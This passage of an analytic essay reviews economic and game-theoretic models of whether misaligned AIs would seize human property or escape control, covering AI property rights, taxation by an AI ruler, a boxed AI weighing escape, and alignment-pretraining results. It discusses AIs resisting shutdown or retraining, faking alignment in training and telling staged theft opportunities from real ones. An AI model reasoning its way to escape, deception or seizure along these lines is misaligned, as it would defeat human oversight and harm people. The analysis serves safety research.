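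*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people could earn their living by checking what AIs do, insuring the results, or offering human company and status. This is weaker support for the claim that taking everything would not pay, because an AI that no court can punish doesn't need insurance against lawsuits, and one that cares nothing for humans won't pay for their company.

The replacement argument applies here too. If robots on the miners' land would bring in more than taxing the miners, s could be higher than T while human work was still worth something.

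Thompson's defence is most convincing before the AI has capable robots. A patient AI that expected capable robots in ten years could tax humans until then and take everything afterwards.

### How patient an AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose power, and Olson points out that rulers may take a short view when their hold on power is insecure. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year.

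Suppose an AI can either tax humans, which yields 40 a year, or take everything, which yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year. Taxing is better only if the AI values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. If its discount factor is 0.95 and it thinks there is a 30% chance each year that a rival or a newer model will replace it, it values next year's income at 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, of this year's. This is just under two-thirds, so it takes everything.

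An AI might also steal early because it has good investment opportunities. If it could grow its resources by more than 50% a year, 100 stolen units would become more than 150 after a year. Unless its tax revenue grew too, it would do better to steal at once, however long it expected to live. The model doesn't include investment, so it leaves out this reason for a long-lived AI to act impatiently.

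Carlsmith and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have suggested that AIs with short-term goals would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. But Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted could backfire, because in his model the impatient AIs are the ones that take everything.

The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), but advised readers not to treat any single paper as conclusive. Patience has the opposite effect in the model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). The AI in this model earns one unit of reward for each step it runs, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. It can instead give up some reward once to remove their control permanently, and Saklakov assumes this always works.

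With a discount factor of 0.99, staying under human control is worth about 50 units to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in doing so. It therefore seizes control if it would lose less than about 49 units. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying under control is worth about 2 units and seizing control is worth at most 1, so the AI wouldn't seize control even if it lost nothing in doing so.

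These results are compatible, because Saklakov's AI is deciding whether to escape human control and Thompson's has already escaped it. A patient AI might seize power and then tax people lightly enough to keep them working. A short-sighted AI would be safer while humans could still shut it down, and more dangerous once they couldn't. So developers who can still shut their AIs down probably gain more from short-sightedness than they risk, provided they don't give such an AI power they can't take back.

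### When the AI comes only once

In the last game the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term interest in what humans produce. Thompson thinks this might happen if many superintelligences each had only weak control over the humans' zinc. He adapts the game from a study of bandit traders in west central Africa.

Humans move first, making either plenty of zinc to sell or only enough for their own use. The AI then steals from them, buys from them or leaves them alone. It gains most by stealing when they have plenty, followed by buying, leaving them alone, and stealing when they have little. Stealing little is worse for it than leaving them alone because theft uses energy, computing power and attention that it could use better elsewhere. Humans most prefer to sell their zinc, then to be left alone with plenty, then to be left alone with little. Being robbed is worse than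 any of these, and worst when they have plenty.

If the humans make plenty of zinc, the AI steals it all, so they make only what they need. The AI can then get a large amount only by paying for it before the humans make it. The humans take the payment, make the zinc and deliver it, because the AI would take whatever they had if they broke their promise.

Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies its value by a discount factor, β. Paying in advance is worth βE to the AI and leaving humans alone is worth I, so the AI pays in advance when β is at least I/E. If E is 40 and I is 20, the threshold is 0.5. A less patient AI leaves the humans alone, and they stay poor.

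The payment has to be something the AI can't take back, such as food that people have already eaten. If the AI paid for zinc in gold, it might steal the gold back when it came to collect the zinc.

Thompson says that human welfare gets worse with each extension of the model, but his own payoffs show the opposite here. Humans do better if the AI meets them once than if it rules them permanently. A patient AI pays them if it meets them once and taxes them if it rules them. An impatient AI leaves them poor in the first case and takes everything in the second.

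Humans do better in the one-off meeting because they can decide how much to produce before the AI acts. Thompson doesn't give them that choice under a permanent ruler. If they had it, they might be able to bargain for lower taxes. The AI in the one-off meeting also can't force people to work. If it could, it wouldn't need to pay them in advance.

Anyone who expects to lose a surplus has a reason not to produce one, whatever everyone else does, so people wouldn't need a well-organised strike to hold back output. But a modern city can't survive without large stocks of food, fuel and machinery, so its people couldn't leave as little to take as a village of subsistence farmers could.

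Machines would weaken the threat further. Suppose the AI builds robots that make zinc, and leaving humans alone is now worth 36 units to it instead of 20. The minimum discount factor at which it will pay in advance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the robots improve until leaving humans alone is worth 44, the threshold is 1.1, above the maximum of 1, so the AI won't pay however patient it is. Humans can bargain only by withholding things the AI can't make more cheaply itself.

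Even then, the AI would leave humans alone only if it had no use for what they already owned. Although it can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up, it can take the mine. If its robots could work the mine, robbing poor people could be worth more to it than ignoring them, whereas Thompson assumes the opposite (I > s). The threat to withhold output protects what people have yet to make, so it does little to protect someone whose wealth is in land.

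### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if humans can't credibly punish it, humans can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

This is right within his model, but it relies on human output staying valuable to the AI and on that output falling after a seizure. If humans couldn't punish the AI or leave, and s were greater than T, even a very patient AI would take everything.

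He briefly discusses an AI that doesn't need human inputs. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal, but might still do serious harm, for example through pollution. People might then be able to pay it to pollute less, and the worse the pollution, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need to offer something the AI couldn't make more cheaply itself or simply take from them. A self-sufficient AI might also want their land, even if it had no use for their work.

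### An AI that can't trust its own agents

An AI might also hold back because any agent it needed to do the taking could take from it too. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) assumes that the strong can take everything from the weak without losing anything themselves. An AI that makes paperclips begins with no power to take anything. It could create another AI that specialises in gaining power, but that AI would have different goals, soon become stronger, and want its maker's resources too. The paperclip AI would then be in the same position as humans who build a superintelligence they can't control. Gans argues that it would understand this and never switch the other AI on.

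The paperclip AI would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they couldn't take resources from it by force. Gans concludes that it would get everything through voluntary trade, and that its existence would leave humans no worse off.

The argument makes the strong assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Gans asks whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by designing its agent to hand over whatever it took. He thinks the agent might keep gathering power anyway, in case its maker needed more later, and use up resources that could have gone into paperclips. But he accepts that an AI might take everything if it could improve itself and keep its original goals, and he leaves open whether it could.

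Copying itself looks like an easier way for an AI to avoid the problem. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, could run a thousand copies of itself with the same goal. None would have a reason to cheat the others, and together they could take far more than one could. Gans's argument is more persuasive for an AI that can become stronger only by training a new system, because it might not be able to control what the new system wanted. That protection would last only until AIs learned to build successors that shared their goals. Thompson doesn't rely on this protection, since he assumes an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates.

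## The case that AIs able to own property would respect human property

Thompson's AI can buy zinc whenever buying suits it. A real AI couldn't buy zinc for itself today, because the law treats the AI as somebody's property. It can't own the zinc, sue a seller who fails to deliver, or keep what it earns. Since it can gain nothing lawfully, theft is tempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. Some writers therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property.

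Two arguments for letting AIs own property rest on different assumptions, though people often conflate them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs with legal rights would gain more by trading with humans than by fighting them. This argument requires humans to have something worth buying. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), argues that AIs with property of their own would be afraid to seize anyone else's, even if human work had become worthless.

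### Why both sides attack when AIs own nothing

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, begin by noting that an AI company may lawfully do more or less anything to its AI. The company can copy, retrain or delete it, and courts and police would take the company's side. The company often has a commercial reason to retrain or delete it. If an AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company gains by switching. The AI can predict this, and it can't pursue its goals after the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. The company may not worry enough about provoking the AI, because the company gets the whole benefit of a better AI, while any retaliation could harm everyone else too.

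Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who each choose once between attacking and ignoring the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. An attack by either side aims at permanent victory, because a partly defeated opponent could strike back.

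| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them, so it attacks. If it expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them, so it attacks again. Humans reason the same way, so both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

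Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the order depends mostly on how much a side gains by striking first. If a one-sided attack brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a good test of a remedy, but that is no evidence that humans and AIs would be in one.

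In the game, threats of punishment don't help. A fine would hardly deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. A peace treaty doesn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

### Why a right not to be deleted isn't enough

A milder reform would forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals, but still let them make it work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans choose whether to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey. Under this reform, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans exploit it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

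This peace is fragile. It requires more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI has to get more than 1,000 and humans have to keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the protection would last, since everything it gained from it would come out of humans' share. And if humans grew kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would do best by attacking them.

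### Many small trades instead of one war

Trade can make both sides better off, but without enforceable contracts an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Since both would cheat, they don't trade.

A contract lets either side sue if the other cheats. After damages and court costs, cheating leaves each side with a payoff of 2, compared with 3 from an honest sale, so both keep the agreement. An AI could then sell a new vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked.

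The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate the computing time as soon as the AI earned it. And it would need the right to sue people who damaged it or its property, because otherwise a buyer could threaten to wreck the AI unless it sold cheaply. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which could imprison rich merchants and seize all their assets. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants because they lost any money they had lent to someone the Inquisition imprisoned.

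They point out that companies already hold these rights without being people. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves, or keep their activities private, because an AI could use any of these rights to become much stronger before humans noticed.

One honest sale earns each side only 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000. But sales can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought.

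### How patient and trusting both sides must be

The figure of 1,667 doesn't include discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally increase the number of rounds needed, but if the players are even slightly too impatient, no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

| Discount factor for each round | Value of trading forever | Rounds before trade beats attack |
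|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |

How demanding a discount factor of 0.9994 per round is depends on how often humans and AIs trade. If they trade once a day, it equals about 0.80 a year, which most savers would meet easily, but if they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. So the argument depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with everything the AI could seize.

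The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, and so loses whatever it had earned from trade. This makes peace look more attractive than it would if the attacker kept those earnings. In a three-round version in the article's appendix, each honest round is worth 4 and an attack is worth 10, so three honest rounds bring 12, more than the 10 from attacking. But an AI that kept its earnings could trade honestly twice, attack in the third round, and finish with 18.

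An AI that could keep its earnings would therefore weigh an attack only against the trade still to come. For peace to remain the better choice, it would need to expect at least 1,667 more rounds at every point. Salib and Goldstein say that peace requires a game with no fixed last round, but an AI that expected robots to replace its human suppliers in ten years would foresee a last round.

Even when trade is worth more than war, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Suppose trade is worth V in total, and one side believes that the other will trade with probability q. Trading brings it qV on average, since it gets nothing if the other side attacks. Attacking brings 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better when

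q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade expected | V | How sure a side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

At 1,667 rounds, peace is the better choice only for a side that is practically certain of the other's good faith. Salib and Goldstein think humans can use the law to signal good faith. If humans gave AIs rights while they could still force AIs to work for nothing, they would give up something valuable, and AIs would have better evidence that humans meant to keep the peace. This is one of the stronger parts of Salib and Goldstein's case because it gives humans a reason to grant rights early even if nobody can estimate V.

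### How strong the AI is, and what humans can sell

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which they describe as roughly human level with a very wide margin on both sides. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about much stronger AIs, which could beat humans with almost no losses and would need nothing from them.

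Proponents think the argument applies to all but extremely powerful AIs, because humans about to lose could still destroy much of what an AI wanted. Humans could prepare for this, for example by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would do great harm to AIs and less to humans.

A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become much stronger and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights it would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the war. They accept that a later war could be worse for humans, and suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without supervision. Fines for breaking these rules would depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, since a violation might do no immediate harm.

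The claim that the AI would attack anyway comes from the prisoner's dilemma. If ordinary supervision could have kept the AI under control, giving it money and property would have made it more dangerous for no benefit.

Proponents also say the argument depends on human work staying valuable. AIs could buy land and goods from humans for a while, but once the AIs had what they wanted, only continuing demand for human work would keep the trade going.

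Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it can hire people to maintain its servers, save its own computing time for mathematics, and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. If it is short of energy, trade breaks down for the reason Yudkowsky gave, since people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for a long time but don't claim that it will. Their argument therefore fails at about the same point as Thompson's, when machines can do the work for less than the AI would have to pay people.

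Proponents cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that people fight less when they have something to lose by fighting. They are weaker evidence about AIs, because neither side in these cases could copy itself or build machines to replace the other.

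### An AI that obeys the law only when it pays

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He thought people should care more about sharing good laws with robots than about giving them the right values.

Barnett describes a paperclip maximiser that obeys the law. If it is free to work and own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips, and it may get more of them that way than by risking a revolt.

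Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a capable AI with no attachment to the law, like the one Barnett describes, would keep looking for opportunities for fraud or theft and take any that looked safe enough.

In Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, an AI gets 3 from an honest sale, 2 from a breach that leads to a lawsuit, and 5 from a breach that nobody can prove. If the chance of escaping a lawsuit is u, cheating is worth 5u + 2(1 − u) on average, which is more than 3 whenever u is above one third. Their contract game excludes undetected cheating by assuming that every victim knows who cheated and can win in court. That would be a strong assumption if the AI were much cleverer than its customers and judges.

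Barnett's argument still holds as a comparison, since a paperclip maximiser with a bank account has more to lose by stealing than one without. Human businesses also do a great deal of honest trade even when they would cheat given the chance. But much of that honesty depends on auditors and rivals who are about as clever as the cheats. In an AI economy, other AIs would have to do the auditing, and they would need their own reasons to report fraud against humans.

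### The fear of being next

Assadi tries to make the case without relying on human work. He imagines a future in which humans are rentiers, who live on returns from property and sell no labour. AIs could easily take that property, but he argues that they wouldn't, because each would fear being next, and because people and AIs who fear expropriation stop working and investing.

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. The company has a commercial interest in those laboratories continuing to build more capable AIs, which is relevant to the argument that such AIs could be safe to live with.

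Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He cites the collapse of the Russian economy under War Communism as an example of what happens when a government takes everything.

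The Alaska example shows that owners can be safe without being able to defend themselves. But Alaska is an easy case. Dividing its wealth among all other Americans would give each of them about $3,000, a small gain for putting the country's whole system of property at risk. Americans can also imagine themselves as Alaskans much more easily than an AI could imagine itself as a human.

For AIs to share this fear, they need property of their own. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, Assadi says the right time to give it to them would be when they have goals that persist from one situation to another, rather than now. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages, and own land or shares. Humans could no longer own the AIs themselves but could still own the companies that made them.

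Filan asks why anyone would then pay to build an AI. Assadi suggests that companies might keep a share of its earnings, or train AIs that want to hand over their wages. He sees the second option as an advantage because it would give companies a direct financial reason to solve alignment. Filan points out that if companies could reliably train AIs to give away their wages, they could probably also train them to respect human property, and would hardly need the law. Assadi agrees that this would be true if the training's effects lasted forever, but he expects the values of later generations of AIs to drift and wants property law to protect humans when they do.

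### Useful and useless owners

In the future Assadi describes, humans no longer do useful work, so AIs might treat taking from humans differently from taking from one another. He answers with an example of three kinds of AI that all do useful work. The A AIs are the least capable, the B AIs are more capable, and the C AIs are the most capable. He argues that if the B and C AIs seize what humans own, the A AIs will notice that they are now the weakest owners.

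Filan objects in the AXRP interview that the AIs could easily distinguish human owners from the A AIs, because the A AIs still do something useful and humans don't. The AIs could therefore expropriate the humans and leave the A AIs alone.

Assadi replies that better models will eventually replace the A AIs, which will then be living off savings like the humans. An AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others take from the obsolete. The B AIs can expect to be replaced in turn, and so can the C AIs if still better models may follow.

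This answer works as long as AIs keep improving and old ones can't keep up. Filan suggests that developers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade. Assadi asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too, but Filan thinks AIs would be much easier to upgrade because nobody designed the human brain for it. If Filan is right, an AI that could always buy the latest improvements would have little to fear from a rule that allowed taking property from those who aren't useful.

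An AI must also care about what happens to its property after it stops working. One that wanted only to finish its current project, or was happy to leave everything to its successor, might not mind the rule.

The C AIs have the least to fear and are the most able to take things. Assadi argues that they would still have to consider how the weaker AIs would react. Suppose the A and B AIs earn 40 units a year, and everything humans own yields 5 units a year. If the A and B AIs responded to a seizure by demanding a quarter more pay to cover the risk that they would be next, the C AIs would pay an extra 10 units a year to gain 5.

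Filan points out that the C AIs might also seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. He also expects that small, cheap AIs would always be the best choice for some repetitive jobs, so the C AIs would just end up having to build more of them.

### How much fear it would take

AIs would gain more from seizing human property if humans owned more. Suppose humans own a share h of everything, and the AIs would divide that share among themselves in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the seizure created a chance r that an AI would later lose everything, its expected wealth would be (1 − r)/(1 − h) times what it has now. The AI does better to leave humans alone when r is greater than h.

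| Humans' share of all property | Chance of being next that deters an AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | Above 1% |
| 10% | Above 10% |
| 50% | Above 50% |
| 90% | Above 90% |

This leaves out the damage that a seizure would do to investment, which would make AIs more cautious, but it still suggests that AIs' fear of having their own property seized next protects humans best when humans own very little. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property through wages and investment, and by then even a small risk of losing it could deter them. That fear would protect humans much less while they still owned half the world.

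Early on, AIs would probably still need human workers, so the incentive to cooperate that Salib and Goldstein describe could protect humans until human work lost its value. The danger would be greatest after that, if humans still owned a great deal. That depends on whether AIs replace human workers faster than they buy up human property.

A few thefts could also weaken everyone's confidence. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone, and that each theft leaves the others with less reason to hold back. If there were 200 such AIs and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but hopes that AIs would police one another, since all of them would lose if the system broke down. However, each AI might prefer to leave the policing to the others.

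### The farmer and the hen

AIs might respect each other's property but not ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* compares an AI that takes from humans with a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. His neighbours don't conclude that he is a thief or start locking up their own goods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could likewise see one another take human property and remain just as willing to trade among themselves. They expect AIs to much prefer this arrangement to pretending that slow and stupid primates own most of the Earth.

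This objection is more serious than Filan's, because Assadi's reply to Filan doesn't answer it. An AI may one day become useless, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that allows taking from useless owners. But it will never become human, so a rule that let AIs take only from humans would put no AI at risk, provided everyone could rely on the rule going no further.

An AI that sees another AI seize a human's land may not know whether the thief did so because the owner was human or because the owner was weak. If weakness was the reason, weak AIs are in danger too. People trust a neighbour who takes eggs from his hens, because they have known many others who did the same and still respected other people's property. AIs would have no such experience when the first seizure happened. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might not need it, because they could inspect one another's minds to check their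 motives. Assadi accepts that his argument applies only if AIs still have to judge one another by past behaviour.

He also asks why AIs would be on one side and humans on the other, since groups containing both might have more in common than all AIs do with one another. In his view, treating AIs as slaves would make that division obvious, because it would give them all the same grievance against the same people. Giving them rights would remove that grievance, though they could still agree to take from humans just because they would gain from it.

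In the AXRP interview, Filan tests the argument using the example of pigs. Some people worry that powerful AIs will treat humans as humans treat animals. If fear of setting a precedent affected behaviour, those people should have stopped eating pigs, but Filan thinks most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian. Assadi replies that humans aren't breaking a shared rule, because animals don't respect any rule against killing either. He adds that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know from the beginning that better AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and most of them don't seem to have changed what they eat because of it.

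Assadi's argument assumes that humans and AIs will have shared one property system for decades, whereas hens have never owned anything or signed a contract. By then an AI might rent its data centre from a human, lend money to a company with human shareholders, and hold shares in a business with mostly human customers. Seizing human property could damage the AI's lease, loan and shares, even if everyone agreed that only human property was at risk.

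A shared property system would protect humans well only if AIs owned many assets that would lose value when humans lost their property. AIs could cancel the human entries in a share register and leave their own alone, and an AI tenant might gain by no longer paying rent to a human landlord. Loans and businesses that depended on human customers would be harder to keep from losing value, but those customers would matter less as their share of total wealth fell.

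## The case that most AIs would be only partly misaligned

Thompson, Salib and Goldstein, and Assadi ask what would restrain an AI that cares nothing for humans. Other writers doubt that many AIs would be so indifferent. If most AIs gave some weight to people or rules, or didn't want very much, few would take what humans own, even where they could gain by it.

### Degrees of alignment

Partial alignment comes in degrees. One measure is how tempting a theft has to be before the AI commits it. If an AI can either earn 5 units lawfully or try to seize 100, it attempts the theft when its chance of success, p, exceeds 5%. If it also counts the theft itself as a loss of c units, it attempts the theft when 100p − c > 5.

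| How much the AI dislikes stealing (c) | Chance it needs to gamble for 100 units | Chance it needs to gamble for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.15% |
| 40 | 45% | 0.45% |
| 95 | It never gambles | 1% |

If an AI's dislike of stealing is worth a fixed number of units, it protects owners much less when there is more to steal. An AI that would never steal would be safe however much it could take. A dislike that grew with the amount at stake would also protect owners fairly well. For example, an AI that counted every attempted theft as a loss of 40% of the amount at stake would always need more than a 40% chance of success before it tried to steal.

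Yudkowsky and Soares object to putting AIs on a single scale like this. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way. The table assumes that the AI dislikes stealing. An AI that only disliked getting caught would behave the same way today, but it would stop holding back once nobody could catch it.

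### What AIs learn from text about AIs

Developers train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then train it further on conduct they approve of. In their writing, people mostly assume that things have owners and that stealing is wrong, so a model might pick up some regard for ownership without anyone trying to teach it.

But people have also written a great deal about AIs that lie, resist shutdown and seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. They compared four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, each trained on about 550 billion words and word fragments. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus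 documents that other AI models had written for the experiment, including news articles, stories and research papers. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The researchers then told each version that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI with almost any misaligned goal, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

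The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
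| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the hope that human writing alone teaches a model enough regard for people. The documents about well-behaved AIs made a much bigger difference. The model trained on them seems to have learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, as its results on the textbook questions suggest.

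Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Developers could get most of this benefit without training a new model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of the initial training, the final model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they added them throughout. The documents lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

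These results are strong evidence that instrumental convergence doesn't determine how an AI behaves. Models of the same size, with similar abilities, faced the same tempting options and gave very different answers because about 1% of their training data differed. The results are much weaker evidence about what a capable AI would do, because the models only chose between two written options, without having to carry either out, and were far less capable than the best models of 2026.

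What a model learns this way may also be easy to undo. Researchers have found that training a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs didn't prevent this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a superintelligence would have many more options than the AI had in training, so good conduct in training is weak evidence of what it would do. Better experiments on today's models couldn't fully answer this objection.

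### What buyers and developers reject

If an AI took everything within reach and did no work, customers would stop paying for it and its developer would retrain or discard it. Companies have a strong reason to look for this fault, since they would often be the first victims. So commercial selection should remove most AIs that steal openly and contribute nothing.

Testing removes AIs for their conduct, so it also keeps an AI that works well now but would steal later. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate AIs: 800 that would never steal, 100 reckless thieves that steal whenever they can, and 100 patient thieves that would steal only if they were nearly certain to get away with it. If tests catch 95 of the reckless thieves and none of the patient ones, 905 candidates remain. The share of thieves has fallen from 20% to about 12%, but 100 of the remaining 105 thieves are patient ones, which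 the tests can't distinguish from honest AIs.

The size of that patient group is a guess. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) describes an argument that it could be very large. Only a few goals amount to following instructions. But an AI with any of countless other long-run goals, such as making paperclips or staples, would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developer would release it with its goals intact. If training were equally likely to produce any goal compatible with good behaviour, nearly all well-behaved AIs would be pretending to be aligned.

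That last assumption is doubtful, because training may favour goals that are simple or quick to learn. Pretending also requires the AI to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and keep track of both its real goal and its pretended one. Thornley and MacAskill think developers may be able to teach an AI simple preferences before it can do all this. They are less hopeful about teaching it to follow instructions properly, which probably takes longer.

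Developers can also stage opportunities to steal and see which AIs take them. This catches AIs that steal recklessly and can deter more patient ones. Suppose an AI would succeed 90% of the time if an opportunity were real, but thinks only one apparent opportunity in twenty is real. It then puts its overall chance of success at 4.5%, just under the 5% it would need to attempt a theft. The deterrent works only if the AI can't tell staged opportunities from real ones, and more capable AIs will probably be better at this.

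Commercial selection has another limit, even when everybody can see what the AI does. Customers will quickly drop an AI that steals from them, but may be slower to drop one that makes them money by cheating somebody else. Courts and regulators can correct this if they impose large enough penalties on the customers. Without such penalties, competition could favour AIs that serve their buyers well at the expense of other property owners.

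### Modest and cautious aims

An AI might also hold back because it doesn't want much or dislikes risk. The idea that this could make AI safer isn't new. In her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, based mostly on work by the researcher Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines a young AI confined to a box. It thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of getting caught and shut down. It can instead cooperate and receive a small reward.

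The AI's choice depends on how much it values additional resources. The 5% threshold applies to an AI that values every unit equally. Suppose it values resources by their square root instead, so that having four times as much is only twice as good. Its lawful 5 units are then worth √5, or about 2.24, and the 100 units are worth √100, or 10. Gambling is worth 10p on average, so the AI gambles only when p exceeds about 22%.

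This is an improvement, but it disappears as the prize grows. If the AI could seize 10,000 units, they would be worth 100 to it, and it would gamble on a 2.2% chance of success. If the value an AI places on resources rises without limit, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble, however poor the odds. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend aiming for an AI for which that value has an upper limit.

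Suppose an AI values x units at 1 − e^(−x/5). Then 5 units are worth 0.63 to it, and 100 units are worth almost 1, the maximum. If it has 5 units, it will risk them all for 100 only if its chance of success is at least 63%, and a bigger prize would make almost no difference.

Real AIs might have a mixture of wants, like the AI Yudkowsky describes, which has ninety-nine modest wants and one open-ended one. In the last column of the table, the AI with a ceiling has one weak extra want, which adds 1 to its total value for every 100,000 units it holds.

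| Units it could seize | Values every unit equally | Square root | Ceiling | Ceiling plus a faint open-ended want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 22% | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% | 63% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.22% | 63% | 5.7% |

An observer couldn't tell the last two AIs apart with 100 units at stake, but one is about eleven times easier to tempt when the stake is a million. The prize might be far larger if an AI could eventually reach other galaxies. An AI whose wants are mostly modest could therefore still be tempted.

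### Paying a cautious AI

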